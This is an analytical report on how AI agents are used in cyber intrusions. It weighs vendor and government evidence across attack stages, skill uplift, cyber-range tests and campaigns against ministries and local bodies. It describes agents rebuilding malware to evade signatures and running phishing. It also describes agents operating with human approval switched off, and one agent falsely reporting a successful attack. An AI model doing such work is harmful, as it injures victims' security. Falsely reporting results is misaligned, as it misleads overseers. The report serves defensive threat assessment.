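Outside evidence doesn't match the 8.6 percent fall in phishing in Anthropic's data. In both of Verizon's last two reports, 16 percent of breaches began with phishing. The security company Sophos (2026) says that AI-assisted deception has gone from experimental to operational, citing underground adverts for voice bots and invented personas, though adverts don't show how much people use these products. Mishcon de Reya takes the fall as a sign that attackers have moved on to more significant uses of AI, but it seems more likely that they get AI help with phishing elsewhere.

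Unit 42, the incident-response team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, drew on hundreds of investigations for its 2026 report. It found attackers using AI to develop tools faster, generate content and speed up reconnaissance, which gives some independent support to Anthropic's finding that preparation dominates. But responders work mainly from traces on the victim's network, and can rarely tell from them whether a person or an agent chose a command. Nearly all the evidence about agents in the later stages therefore comes from the companies that run the models.

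### What ATT&CK leaves out

All 13,873 observations fitted existing ATT&CK categories, which Guru and colleagues consider a problem. Suppose two groups break into the ministry from the earlier example using the same twenty techniques. One group types every command over three weeks, while the other gives an agent the goal and has the staff database by evening. The two intrusions would look identical in ATT&CK. When the study was published, ATT&CK had no identifiers for an agent that links the stages of an attack by itself, changes course in response to what it finds or acts without human intervention.

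MITRE's entry for GTG-1002 has identifiers for generating content and collecting data automatically, but none for the agents working with minimal human involvement. That detail is only in the written description, so an analyst who searches or counts by identifier will miss it.

MITRE's October 2026 release added AI-focused and AI-enabled techniques, along with an entry for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. Guru and colleagues also want categories that span the existing tactics and cover orchestration and decision-making. These would help analysts compare published cases but would be harder to use during an investigation, because a victim's logs record the commands and their timing but not whether a person or an agent chose them.

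### Stage by stage

The table combines the study with the individual cases. A strong rating means that responders outside Anthropic report the same use of AI, and a moderate rating means that several detailed cases agree but all come from Anthropic. Even where the rating is strong, the evidence that attackers used AI at that stage is much better than the evidence of how far an agent worked alone.

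The cases differ most over exfiltration. In GTG-1002, a person made the final decision. In another case, Anthropic says agents did nearly all of the work when a suspected affiliate of the criminal group ShinyHunters took login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours.

| Stage | What agents did | What people kept | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Wrote and disguised malware, looked for unreported flaws, rebuilt tools that security products had detected | Setting goals, refining the automated workflows | Strong: 69 percent of accounts developed capabilities, and Unit 42 reports faster development |
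| Reconnaissance | Mapped several targets at once, compiled lists of people to phish | Choosing targets | Strong: GTG-1002, GTG-20006 and GTG-10007, with similar findings from Unit 42 |
| Initial access | Ran phishing operations, found and exploited weaknesses | Approving the break-in, in GTG-1002 | Moderate: several detailed cases |
| Lateral movement | Tried stolen credentials and moved between systems | Giving direction, authorising access to the most sensitive systems | Moderate, but the thinnest: 54 accounts and a few detailed cases |
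| Collection | Searched databases, copied mailboxes, sorted records by value | Reviewing the stolen data | Moderate: several detailed cases |
| Exfiltration | Packaged data and moved it out in bulk | Approving what left the network, in GTG-1002 | Moderate: clear that agents do it, mixed on how much people supervise |

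## Whether agents lower the skill an intrusion needs

People who say that AI lowers the barrier to hacking may mean any of four things. Novices may become competent enough to get from one compromised laptop into the rest of a network, which they couldn't do before. Experts may carry out intrusions that were once too hard for them. One person may be able to attack more targets, or intrusions may take less time.

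Each effect would worry the ministry for a different reason. Only the novice effect increases the number of people who could steal the staff database. If agents extend what experts can do, that number stays the same, but the ministry's better defences stop fewer of those people. Wider coverage mostly hurts organisations that never justified a week of a skilled operator's time, such as a regional pensions office. Faster intrusions leave less time between the first alert and the loss of the data.

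Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm an attacker does with AI than without it, and looks for it in speed, scale and depth. Speed and scale each match one of the four effects. Much of the disagreement is about beginners, but depth could mean either that a beginner gets in or that an expert gets further. Measuring uplift also requires a comparison with attackers who have no agent, and neither GTG-1002 nor the other published cases include one.

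### Three premises and a conclusion

The argument that agents will produce more serious attackers has three premises:

1. A shortage of skilled people kept down the number of serious intrusions.
2. Agents can do those people's work.
3. Hostile actors can get hold of such agents.

If all three are true, more actors can mount serious intrusions, but they won't necessarily do so. A protester who is now able to steal from a ministry, for example, may still be deterred by the risk of prison.

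The idea that agents "do the work" is also ambiguous. It could mean that they add to the labour of an existing attacker with the expertise to direct them, or that they let someone who can't tell good work from bad become an attacker. Only the second would show that agents lower the skill an intrusion needs, and most of the published evidence is about agents used by people with at least some training.

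### Skill was only sometimes the bottleneck

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic says attackers were held back by a shortage of working exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) and of operators skilled enough to use them. That is probably right for well-defended networks, but it was never quite true of badly defended ones. Most of the intrusions by suspected ShinyHunters affiliates began with compromised credentials, and logging in with a working password takes little skill. Organisations also leave known flaws open for weeks, according to Verizon's repair figures, and attackers can download ready-made code to exploit many of them.

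Time, motive, fear of arrest and the difficulty of turning stolen data into money more likely limited attacks on such organisations. An agent saves time but doesn't supply a motive. In the criminal cases Anthropic describes, people still handled the money.

Skill matters more during lateral movement, when intruders who have compromised one machine try to reach others on the network. If a shortage of skilled attackers ever protected the ministry, it probably did so at this stage.

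### Tests on simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has them attack simulated networks called cyber ranges. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, which simulates a small, weakly defended company network with an attack route planted for models to find.

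The AI Security Institute then built a harder test, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route for attackers. The National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. Designing, building and hardening the network took five months. On 1 December, the institute announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had broken into it without human help in every run they completed. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the times and costs.

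| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The five hours in Constantin's headline was the length of GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run, which cost about $50. The median cost and time are a better guide, and they work out to roughly $11 per hour of running time, far less than a skilled security tester charges. The model also succeeded in all twelve attempts, which would happen less than one time in twenty if its true success rate on this range were below about 78 percent.

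Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the institute observed the models forming hypotheses, testing them and building their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before. To do this kind of work, a human operator would have to understand a network rather than just follow a manual.

It is much less certain that this result applies to a real ministry. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team, so nobody could respond to an alarm during a fifteen-hour run. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which left fewer ways in but also less to search. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute intended. They had no login credentials, but they started with roughly the access an intruder has after breaching a first machine. The result is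 therefore better evidence about lateral movement, where evidence from real attackers is thinnest, than about getting in.

GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July 2026, so the improvement from no successes to twelve out of twelve took a few months. These results may exaggerate the improvement a little. The institute notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompting, and the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* reports that higher limits on computing power change the capability a test measures.

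Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the same two generations of model, partly on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra's success rate was 63 percent on challenges graded Easy, 30 percent on Medium and 39 percent on Hard, against 14, 15 and 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved a challenge graded Elite. The newer model did better on Hard than on Medium, and the older one's results barely varied with the grade. This pattern may be noise, but if the grades reflect difficulty for people, it may also mean that human difficulty is a poor guide to what a model can do. That would be a problem for a novice, who couldn't predict where the agent would fail and so would have to be able to recognise the failure afterwards.

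Neither test involved a novice operator. Zero Energy is still useful evidence for the novice effect, because nobody corrected the models during the intrusion, and the middle of it needed no skilled operator. A novice attacking the ministry would still have to gain initial access, avoid detection, and recognize findings that the agent had invented.

### Getting hold of a capable agent

The public cannot use the version of GPT-6.2 Astra that beat Zero Energy, which was a pre-release model that the institute tested with its cyber safeguards disabled. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI launched the model with tighter safeguards and meant a more permissive version only for approved security users. The criminals who attacked about thirty AI companies in four days tried to get access to a pre-release Claude model. Anthropic says they tried more than a dozen routes and all failed.

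Ordinary commercial agents are much easier to get. Attackers can open an account and use it until the company bans them, or steal somebody else's access. A French-speaking hacktivist, whom Anthropic calls GTG-50029, ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen access keys. The keys' owners paid for the computing, and the hacktivist's activity blended in with theirs.

Attackers can also download open-weight models, which trail the best closed models by months rather than years. The AI Security Institute warns, however, that the past gap doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the latest jumps in hacking ability.

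A model also needs a scaffold, which GTG-1002's operators had to work hard to build. Building one used to be a job for experienced engineers, but Anthropic now reports that public attack frameworks such as PentAGI reproduce much of the same scaffolding for anyone who downloads them. CyberStrikeAI is another open-source tool of this kind. Security testers have legitimate uses for these frameworks, so we can't infer from their spread how many attackers run them.

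CyberInsider reports that Google watched a China-linked espionage group try to design an agent that could explore a target's network and reason about what to do next. The group presumably had better resources than a hobbyist, but it never managed to build the agent.

So hostile actors can obtain capable agents, though probably not yet ones that match the Astra models without safeguards. Any estimate of what novices can do today has to start from these weaker agents.

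### Two small operations on Claude

People who say that students can now do a state's work are most often thinking of GTG-10007. Anthropic placed the group's Chinese-speaking operators in Changsha, in Hunan province, and identified two of them as undergraduates in a school of computer and communication engineering. The group targeted roughly fifty organisations in education, retail, energy, technology, healthcare, finance, manufacturing and government.

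The agents did much of this work without the operators. A lead agent divided reconnaissance and the work inside networks among many sub-agents running in parallel. The system saved target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions between sessions, so an operator could resume a campaign where it had stopped. Thirteen other agents collected material from websites on a schedule. The operators mostly developed the workflows, read the output and stepped in when there was an opening to exploit.

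Anthropic describes three successes. The group copied hundreds of megabytes of students' personal data from an education technology company. It reached a retailer's live systems and showed that it could change them. It also retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. (Anthropic also writes that the group's hands-on work targeted only victims in China, which is hard to reconcile with the Southeast Asian records unless an automated workflow took them.) Three out of fifty is 6 percent, or somewhat more if Anthropic left out lesser breaches.

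The two undergraduates were starting careers in hacking and were more skilled than the word "undergraduates" suggests. One had been an intern at Sangfor, a Chinese security company, and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another, QiAnXin. Their case is good evidence that a junior team with agents can run a programme that would probably have needed a larger and more senior team before, but it is little evidence of what novices could do.

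In one respect, the group did perform well above its apparent skill level. It found unreported flaws, which would put it in Tier III of the Defense Science Board's pyramid, and produced working exploits for several families of network equipment. But when the operators worked by hand, they gained some of their access through weak or stolen passwords and exposed management consoles. It isn't clear how much the group's most advanced ability contributed to the three breaches.

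GTG-50029, the hacktivist with the stolen keys, worked alone, targeting European political parties, media, think tanks and their software suppliers in the spring of 2026. With Claude's help, the hacktivist developed an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in website software, and the exploit worked on at least four victims' sites. The agents took about 140,000 records from a platform for managing political campaigns, some of which included people's political opinions.

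Anthropic presents this as AI turning low-level hacktivists into advanced persistent threats. The hacktivist did achieve serious results for one person working alone, but we can't tell from this case whether AI gave a low-skilled person new abilities or saved a skilled person time. The hacktivist built a custom scanner and a framework for managing sub-agents, and either an experienced programmer or a beginner with a good coding agent could have produced the same tools.

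### A solo operator whose agent failed

Unit 42 documented a case that fits the skill argument less well. A Chinese-speaking operator in Zhuhai, apparently working alone and with no known state link, ran a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek through Hermes Agent, an open-source agent framework. The operator tried to exploit more than 460 targets, partly through the agent and partly by hand.

From a session on 7 May 2026, Unit 42 recovered no human instructions after the initial task. The agent picked a serious, publicly known flaw and found 84 installations of the affected product. One ran a vulnerable version, but its settings blocked the attack. The agent decided the product wasn't worth more effort, compared ten product families and switched to a more widely used one with 25,209 installations in China. It sampled about 100 of these, probed roughly 40 and found three vulnerable versions.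 The attack on these failed too, because it needed a page that anyone could open and the owners had put theirs behind a login. A scan of more than fifty other systems found nothing better.

The same operator, working by hand with ordinary scanners and scripts, took data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 systems. All the confirmed successes came from manual work and used known flaws. Counting each system separately, that is 14 successes in about 460 attempts, or 3 percent, but the true totals are unknown because the operator had deleted a list of further targets.

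In response to an instruction, the agent then started a file server from the wrong folder, which exposed the operator's whole workspace, including access keys, target lists and session logs. Unit 42 learned of the campaign from these files.

Unit 42 argues that the attack only narrowly failed, since it would have worked on targets with weaker settings. That may be so, but requiring a login is a fairly basic precaution, and the agent noticed that the attack couldn't get past one only after it had chosen the product and started probing. An experienced attacker might have checked that first. Unit 42 also estimates that the agent did in minutes targeting analysis that would have taken hundreds of hours by hand. Some of that saving is real, particularly in reading about and comparing flaws, but conventional scanners have counted and sorted exposed systems for years.

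This agent ran on a model that the operator seems to have chosen for its weak restrictions, so its results don't show that agents in general don't work. The operator had also tried American tools. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had blocked requests and that it had disabled an account it believes belonged to this campaign. The case does show that an agent can change plans quite sensibly on its own and still achieve less than its operator.

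### Google's September report

Google's threat intelligence group sees attackers through its own products and investigations, so it provides a useful check on Anthropic. The best-known case in Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 8 September, occurred in the second quarter. Morris's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* describes an attacker, probably after money, who compromised a cloud environment and then used an AI coding chatbot to build and run a mass credential theft. The campaign took less than six hours.

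Accounts of the case differ on whether the attackers used agents to break in or only afterwards. Woollacott (2026), in *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, writes that they used agents for the initial compromise too. If a person broke in and the AI took over afterwards, the case mainly shows somebody who could already hack working faster, whereas if agents did both, it comes closer to showing an agent supplying the skill.

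According to CyberInsider, Google also found an exposed server with an automated reconnaissance platform that could organise and check more than 23,800 stolen secrets, such as credentials for cloud and AI services. That is too many for a person to sort by hand in a reasonable time, but a simple script could test most of them, so AI may account for only part of the gain.

Press reports claimed more than these cases show. The headline *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) is at least about reach, which fits the evidence on coverage. *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026) opens by claiming that AI has removed the skill advantage of state-sponsored hackers. For the Anthropic cases, "reduced" would be safer than "removed".

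In September, Google had not yet seen attackers run operations autonomously from end to end. That may have changed by November. The subtitle of that month's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) refers to agentic activity crossing "a significant threshold", and Google announced the report under the heading *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026).

### More targets per person

These operators may not be typical. Anthropic selects notable cases, which are more likely to be successes. Unit 42 found its operator because the operator made a mistake, and careless operators are more likely to be found that way. We also don't see the beginners who gave up quickly, and there may be many of them.

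Wider coverage is the best supported of the four effects. GTG-10007's agents kept researching and collecting while the hackers were away, and GTG-1002's agent mapped several targets at once while people spent only minutes on approvals. An agent can widen coverage by working unattended, even if it is no better or faster than a person.

A hypothetical example shows how agents can help an operator even when few attempts succeed. If a skilled operator works 2,000 hours a year and spends 40 hours on each target, they can try 50 targets. If one attempt in five succeeds, that produces 10 breaches. If agents cut the operator's time to two hours per target, the same person can try 1,000 targets, and even a success rate of one in twenty produces 50 breaches. The success rates in the real cases, 3 and 6 percent, are close to one in twenty. At those rates, an operator working by hand would make only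 two or three breaches a year.

Some of the coverage has nothing to do with AI, as the solo operator's scanners show. But a scanner stops once it has listed the vulnerable machines, whereas an agent can go on to try to break into them and, if it succeeds, look around inside.

The evidence for speed is nearly as good, but it lacks a baseline. Google's attacker needed under six hours, and in one ShinyHunters case Anthropic saw an attacker go from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud environment in about three hours. Skilled intruders could be quick before agents existed, and 15.4 hours on Zero Energy is not obviously faster than a good human team. Agents most clearly save the operator's own time, which makes wider coverage possible.

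There is decent evidence that agents let people with some training do more than they otherwise could, though most of it concerns finding and exploiting software flaws. GTG-10007 and GTG-50029 both found and exploited such flaws, and their work would have been less surprising from established teams.

The novice effect has the weakest support from real attacks. The most likely examples turn out to be computing students, a self-described security researcher and a hacktivist of unknown ability. According to Anthropic, ShinyHunters affiliates often didn't understand the networks they were stealing from, but a skilled hacker can also be unfamiliar with a victim's network. The weak correlation between skill and risk among the 832 banned accounts isn't good evidence for the effect either, because Anthropic's risk score does not measure success.

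The best reason to expect more from novices is Zero Energy, where an agent did the skilled work inside the network without a skilled person. If attackers obtain equally capable models without safeguards, a beginner will mainly need to supply a target, a way in and a means of avoiding detection. Stolen passwords already provide a way into many organisations. The test was not designed to measure whether the agent could also stay hidden from a security team looking for it.

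## Attacks on government bodies

GTG-20006, the Russian espionage group whose scheduled jobs renewed its stolen access, also used coding agents to help it avoid detection. Anthropic found that the agents rebuilt the group's hacking tools whenever security products began to recognise them. Among the groups known to have used coding agents against governments, the public evidence of a state link is strongest for GTG-20006.

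### GTG-20006

Anthropic counts more than 20 organisations among the group's targets, including ministries, defence and intelligence bodies, embassies, think tanks and arms companies. Most are in Ukraine or elsewhere in Europe. The figure covers planning and reconnaissance as well as live intrusions, so it is not a count of breaches. It also looks conservative, because the group scanned the email and remote-access systems of more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations alone.

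The group stole email from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office, a military education institute and a regional intergovernmental body. At a government technology authority in North Africa, it used stolen credentials to take over the central account server. It then copied more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on more than half a million companies. Anthropic treats this authority as an exception because most of the targets were linked to Ukraine or military drones.

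The group exported mailboxes in bulk from at least two makers of drone components and stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, reports that the group then spent several days using Claude to reverse-engineer the system, which revealed the parts list, the suppliers and an unannounced product.

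The group reached some victims through hotel Wi-Fi. It broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels and redirected guests' traffic to its own servers, where fake update pages offered them malware. It combined data stolen from guests' devices with data from hotel booking systems to choose targets, and it was especially interested in Ukrainian officials and drone manufacturers. A ministry has very little control over the Wi-Fi in hotels where its officials stay.

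Microsoft (2026) saw the same hotel campaign from early May and attributes it to Storm-2945, which it considers part of a larger group called Midnight Blizzard. It points to similar phishing methods, ways of stealing mail and victims. The US and UK governments attribute Midnight Blizzard to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. Forest Blizzard, whose members asked OpenAI's models about radar, is a separate group that belongs to the GRU. Anthropic is more careful than Microsoft, calling its attribution "consistent with" public reporting on Midnight Blizzard and adding that one operator speaks Russian.

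Microsoft's and Anthropic's accounts are not fully independent, because Microsoft thanks Anthropic and OpenAI for their help and Anthropic cites Microsoft. Still, Microsoft could compare the campaign with its own records of Midnight Blizzard's earlier phishing, which go back to August 2024. The governments' attribution covers the parent group, and Microsoft judged that the 2026 campaign was linked to it. Even so, there is much more public evidence for this attribution than for that of GTG-1002.

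Agents worked at every stage. They built target lists, registered web domains, sent phishing messages and watched for victims who fell for them. They ran some commands inside victims' networks, collected credentials and moved between systems under a person's direction. They also extracted and organised hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. In the phishing work, the person stepped in mostly to adjust the agents' written instructions. The agents came close to orchestrating the phishing and the upkeep of tools, but inside networks they seem to have acted more as executors of a person's instructions.

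### Tools that agents rebuild

Many security products recognise malware by its signature, a pattern taken from a previously caught sample. A signature doesn't protect the first victims, and much of its value to defenders has always come from forcing attackers to replace a tool that may have taken weeks to build.

GTG-20006 automated the work of replacing detected malware. Some agents monitored whether security products had detected the group's malware. When a product had, other agents altered and rebuilt the malware until it was no longer detected, and the new version then went into use. The group's Windows malware also froze security updates on the victim's machine, so the machine might never receive a signature for the version already running on it.

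A signature that detects an attacker's tool helps defenders only until the attacker replaces that tool. If agents cut the replacement time from three weeks to three hours, the security company probably spends longer writing and testing the signature than the signature stays useful. Anthropic concludes that AI "has inverted the cost back onto defenders", though it says a few lines later that this holds "at least in theory". That qualification is fair, because Anthropic has not published how long a rebuild took, how many versions the agents produced or how often a rebuilt tool got past a real victim's defences.

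Signatures are still useful in some ways, even against a group like this. They catch other attackers who use old versions of the malware, and they help organisations search their records for past intrusions. An agent can also test malware only against the security products it has access to, and changing a file does not hide what an intruder does next, such as exporting years of mail in one night.

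GTG-20006 stole much of the mail without malware, by tricking people into approving its access on Microsoft's genuine sign-in page, which left no malicious file for a scanner to detect. Microsoft says the technique isn't fundamentally new. Agents that rebuild tools therefore badly weaken file scanning, which is one layer of defence, but these attackers were already bypassing it in much of their work.

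### The July campaign

In June 2026 Hunt.io, a security company that looks for servers attackers have left exposed, found one whose operators kept 2,431 files in a folder that anyone could open. The files included victims' source code, copied login pages, notes in Simplified Chinese and an AI agent's output. Hunt.io published the case in July as *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek to Target Government* (2026). Files like these are more direct evidence than a model company's summary because the operators didn't choose what to reveal, but they cover only what the operators saved there.

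In Thailand, the operators broke into a government administrative system and took a database of employees' names, national ID numbers and positions. They were still using the system on 9 June. About 40 percent of the files in the folder mention the system, so the operators were evidently interested in this office in particular.

In Afghanistan, the hackers broke into an application that citizens use to send complaints to the government. They took its source code and encryption keys, as well as database credentials that gave them access to the complaints. They could have read new complaints as they came in and seen whom each one named, though Hunt.io does not say that they did.

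The operators also breached two Taiwanese companies, a chemical manufacturer and a multinational maker of telecoms equipment. From the first they took source code and database information, and at the second they got into cloud accounts. They carried out reconnaissance on eight more Taiwanese companies, in shipping, drones, robotics and computing, without breaking into any as far as Hunt.io could tell. (Hunt.io's list of key findings mentions attacks on government systems in Taiwan, but both of the breaches it goes on to describe are at companies.)

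The operators did little against American government bodies. The scanning logs list two NASA systems, and nothing suggests that the operators went back to either. They had also copied web pages from the Council of the District of Columbia and Delaware County, Pennsylvania. One copied login page was complete, but others lacked images or styling, and Hunt.io found no code in the pages for capturing passwords. The operators may have planned to capture passwords on the server instead, or they may not have finished the pages.

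Hunt.io reports that the operators scanned 5,890 government hosts across ten countries and ranked them with an automated score. A host is one machine or address, and a single ministry can have hundreds. Hunt.io describes two government breaches in detail. Ranking scan results is an old practice that doesn't require AI, so the 5,890 hosts are better evidence of the operators' ambition than of the agent's ability.

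#### One company's agent, another company's model

The operators used Claude Code with DeepSeek-v4-pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Claude Code managed the sessions and ran the commands, while the model chose what to try and wrote the scripts. Hunt.io calls this a split between two models, but Claude Code is a scaffold that normally runs on Anthropic's models.

Anthropic caught GTG-1002 because the group's requests went to Claude. When hackers run Claude Code with a DeepSeek model, the requests go to DeepSeek instead. Anthropic then probably sees little or nothing of them, and closing a Claude account would not interrupt the work. A headline about hackers using Claude Code can therefore refer to an intrusion in which Claude made none of the decisions.

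In the saved sessions, which run from 8 to 12 June, the agent revised attacks that had failed. Following a file of standing instructions, it also built, tested and refined copied web pages for several targets. Test entries in the Thai database suggest that someone was also working by hand, and Hunt.io takes the inconsistent folder names as a sign that several operators worked independently. It looks like a team used the agent to carry out tasks for long stretches, though Hunt.io does not estimate how much of the work the agent did.

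#### The payment firms

The same servers held material from a parallel effort against financial companies. The clearest result came from a large payment processor, where the operators extracted details of four website administrator accounts. Hunt.io checked the names against LinkedIn and found matching employees at the company. Other files show failed attempts to guess passwords and an interest in billing platforms in Europe, Australia and Asia. Hunt.io reports no access to the systems that move money and no theft of funds.

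Espionage or ordinary crime could explain this interest. Hunt.io considers the language, the Hong Kong servers and the choice of government targets consistent with activity based in China, but it does not name a group. On this evidence, a state link is little more than plausible.

### The September campaign

*Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* (Hunt.io, September 2026) describes another campaign. The worst breach was at the government of Fengtai, a district of Beijing. The operator got in through a web application that staff used for office work and reached the database servers behind it. The operator took 822 staff account records, Windows credentials and some health documents, including a report with information about patients, and also created a high-privilege account that could have survived removal of the malware.

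The operator accessed students' conversations with an AI education service and gained full control of a university's campus-card database. The operator also targeted Taiwan's Kuomintang party archives and Indonesia's foreign ministry, but Hunt.io does not list either as a confirmed breach.

The operator's orchestration software, SecFlow, split each objective into tasks for specialised agents and could switch between Claude, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen without changing the task. It kept each agent's findings in shared storage so that later agents could start from them.

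The shared storage also carried a mistake into later tasks. One agent reported, without evidence, that an attack had worked. More than 27 follow-up tests failed, yet agents continued to receive assignments that assumed the attack had succeeded. The operator's rules required reproducible results and evidence of impact before the system accepted a finding, but this automated checking did not stop the error. GTG-1002's operators had handled the same problem by reading the output themselves.

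It is less clear how much of the Fengtai breach the agents carried out. Hunt.io attributes some steps to "the operator" and others to "the agent", and the Fengtai files were on a different server from the orchestration software. Hunt.io says the AI organised the campaign's work, while the exploitation still depended on conventional scripts, leaked credentials and published attack code.

### Thailand's finance ministry

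Also in July, Hunt.io and the security researcher Bob Diachenko published *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* (2026). Their evidence again came from folders that the attackers had left open, this time while the intrusion was still under way. Hermes is the open-source framework that the solo operator in Zhuhai used. In the Thai attack, the operator had switched off its requests for human approval.

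Hunt.io concludes that the operator compromised several systems in Thailand's finance ministry, but does not know how the operator first got in. The operator's AI agent examined machines for ways to gain higher permissions and searched a web server's folders, which held evaluation forms and personnel records going back to 2012. Hunt.io found no sign that any of this data left the network. According to The Record's *Hackers used autonomous AI agent to spy on Thailand's finance ministry*, the ministry has not commented publicly on the intrusion and did not answer the outlet's questions.

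The five published log files show Hermes only exploring the finance ministry's systems and looking for higher permissions, without anyone approving its commands. That is notable, but it doesn't establish Hunt.io's claim that Hermes largely drove the attack. Although the custom malware and the scripts aimed at the ministry's data servers came from the same folders, a person could have run them by hand.

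The evidence of a state link is weaker here than in the other cases. Hunt.io has only low-to-medium confidence that the operator speaks Chinese or knows the language very well, and many such people have no connection with a government.

### Whether the cases overlap

Two of Hunt.io's cases involve Thai government systems within a few weeks of each other, but they are probably separate intrusions. The operators in the first case ran Claude Code, those in the finance ministry case ran Hermes, and the servers and malware were different. Both groups rented servers in Hong Kong and had the same remote-control tool, but anyone can rent such servers and the tool is public.

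Hunt.io found only one Thai target in the files from the first campaign and did not name it, so two operators could have broken into the same ministry. Hunt.io calls the September campaign separate from the July one, with different servers, tools and targets, but no public evidence rules out a shared operator or employer. By contrast, the hotel attacks that Microsoft and Anthropic both describe are a single campaign.

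| Case | Government data taken | Agents' part | Evidence of a state link |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006 | Mailboxes, more than 300,000 identity records | Ran phishing, rebuilt tools, worked inside networks under direction | Strong: Microsoft ties the hotel campaign to an SVR group |
| July campaign | Thai employees' details, Afghan source code and credentials | Revised attacks and phishing pages, ran commands | Plausible: language, servers and choice of targets |
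| September campaign | Fengtai staff accounts, credentials and health documents | Divided work among specialised agents | Weak: Chinese-speaking, but attacked Chinese public bodies too |
| Thai finance ministry | None known | Explored systems without human approval | Very weak: even the operator's language is uncertain |

Other attacks don't belong in the table because nobody has explained what the AI did. In late November 2026, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions took online services down as a precaution after an attack. *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham called the attack AI-enabled and cited its speed and nature. Burnham did not say whether AI had helped human hackers or an agent had carried out the attack. As with GTG-1002's request rate, speed alone is poor evidence for either.

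### Small public bodies

Delaware County and Fengtai District are not obvious top priorities for a foreign intelligence service. Hunt.io attributes the appeal of the two American bodies to their contracts, their dealings with suppliers and their letters from residents. Those attractions are not new, but adding another county to the list of targets now seems to take less work, because an agent that has already copied one login page can copy another with little extra effort from its operator.

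*China-Linked Hackers Targeted Governments Across Asia. We Hacked Their Infrastructure*, by the security company VULONE, describes a single operator whose AI agents ran 66 operations between 24 September and 14 October 2026. The targets included Vietnam's defence ministry, Taiwan's legislature and Indonesia's state intelligence agency, as well as airlines and a bicycle maker. VULONE found no evidence of state sponsorship and judges that the operator was after money.

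Sixty-six operations in three weeks is a rate of more than 1,100 a year, close to the thousand targets a year in the hypothetical example of an operator with agents. By VULONE's count, 48 of the 66 (73 percent) gained some access. The earlier cases had success rates of 3 and 6 percent, but the figures aren't comparable. This operator may have opened a project only after a scan had found something promising, and some of the successes may rest on the agents' own records, which can be wrong. Even if half of the 48 successes were false, one person would have got into 24 organisations in three weeks.

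Local bodies have been among the victims. The Hacker News' *Taiwan-Based Hacker Used BOSSAI AI Agents to Steal Taipei Emergency Dispatch Records* (2026) reports that a lone attacker took the city's emergency records and collected data from organisations in three countries. In the United States, CISA says it has responded to "numerous" incidents involving AI attack frameworks at federal agencies, at state, local, tribal and territorial governments, and at critical infrastructure operators. *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) adds that a spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies were affected.

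"Numerous" is hard to use in an assessment because, without a count or a figure from before agents, nobody outside CISA can tell whether small bodies now make up a larger share of the victims. The frameworks CISA lists are also available to criminals and hobbyists. There is fairly good evidence that somebody with an agent could successfully attack small public bodies, but still little evidence that governments are using agents to attack them, and much of that little is the unfinished pages for Delaware County.

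### Reading what they steal

A government that stole a million documents used to have to find people to read them. Suppose a group steals 200 gigabytes of email, or two million messages averaging 100 kilobytes each. A reader who spent ten seconds on each message would need more than 5,500 hours, or nearly three working years, and would have to know the language. AI agents working in parallel could do a first sort in days, perhaps less.

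GTG-20006's agents organised stolen data on about this scale, and GTG-1002's agent had already sorted stolen records by their value to an intelligence service. The students in GTG-10007 did similar work with public material, using an automated system to summarise the documents their agents had collected, score them and lay out the results like intelligence reports.

How much an agent helps depends on the kind of record. Identity records are structured, so an ordinary database query can find everyone born in a certain town without AI. The 300,000 records from North Africa would therefore have been about as dangerous before agents existed. An agent helps more with free text, because a complaint has to be read to find out that it accuses a particular police commander. The Afghan application held complaints of that kind. No public evidence shows that the July operators used an agent to read them,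 but an agent could easily have done so.

The agents' first sorting of stolen messages will contain errors, since the same kinds of agents presented public information as secret discoveries. An analyst who wants the fifty most useful messages out of two million can tolerate these errors, because checking fifty or even five hundred messages is quick. The errors are more serious for the people named in the messages, because a false match could bring them under suspicion. The sorting also leaves a department less time to warn people before anybody reads the stolen files.

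### Old weaknesses

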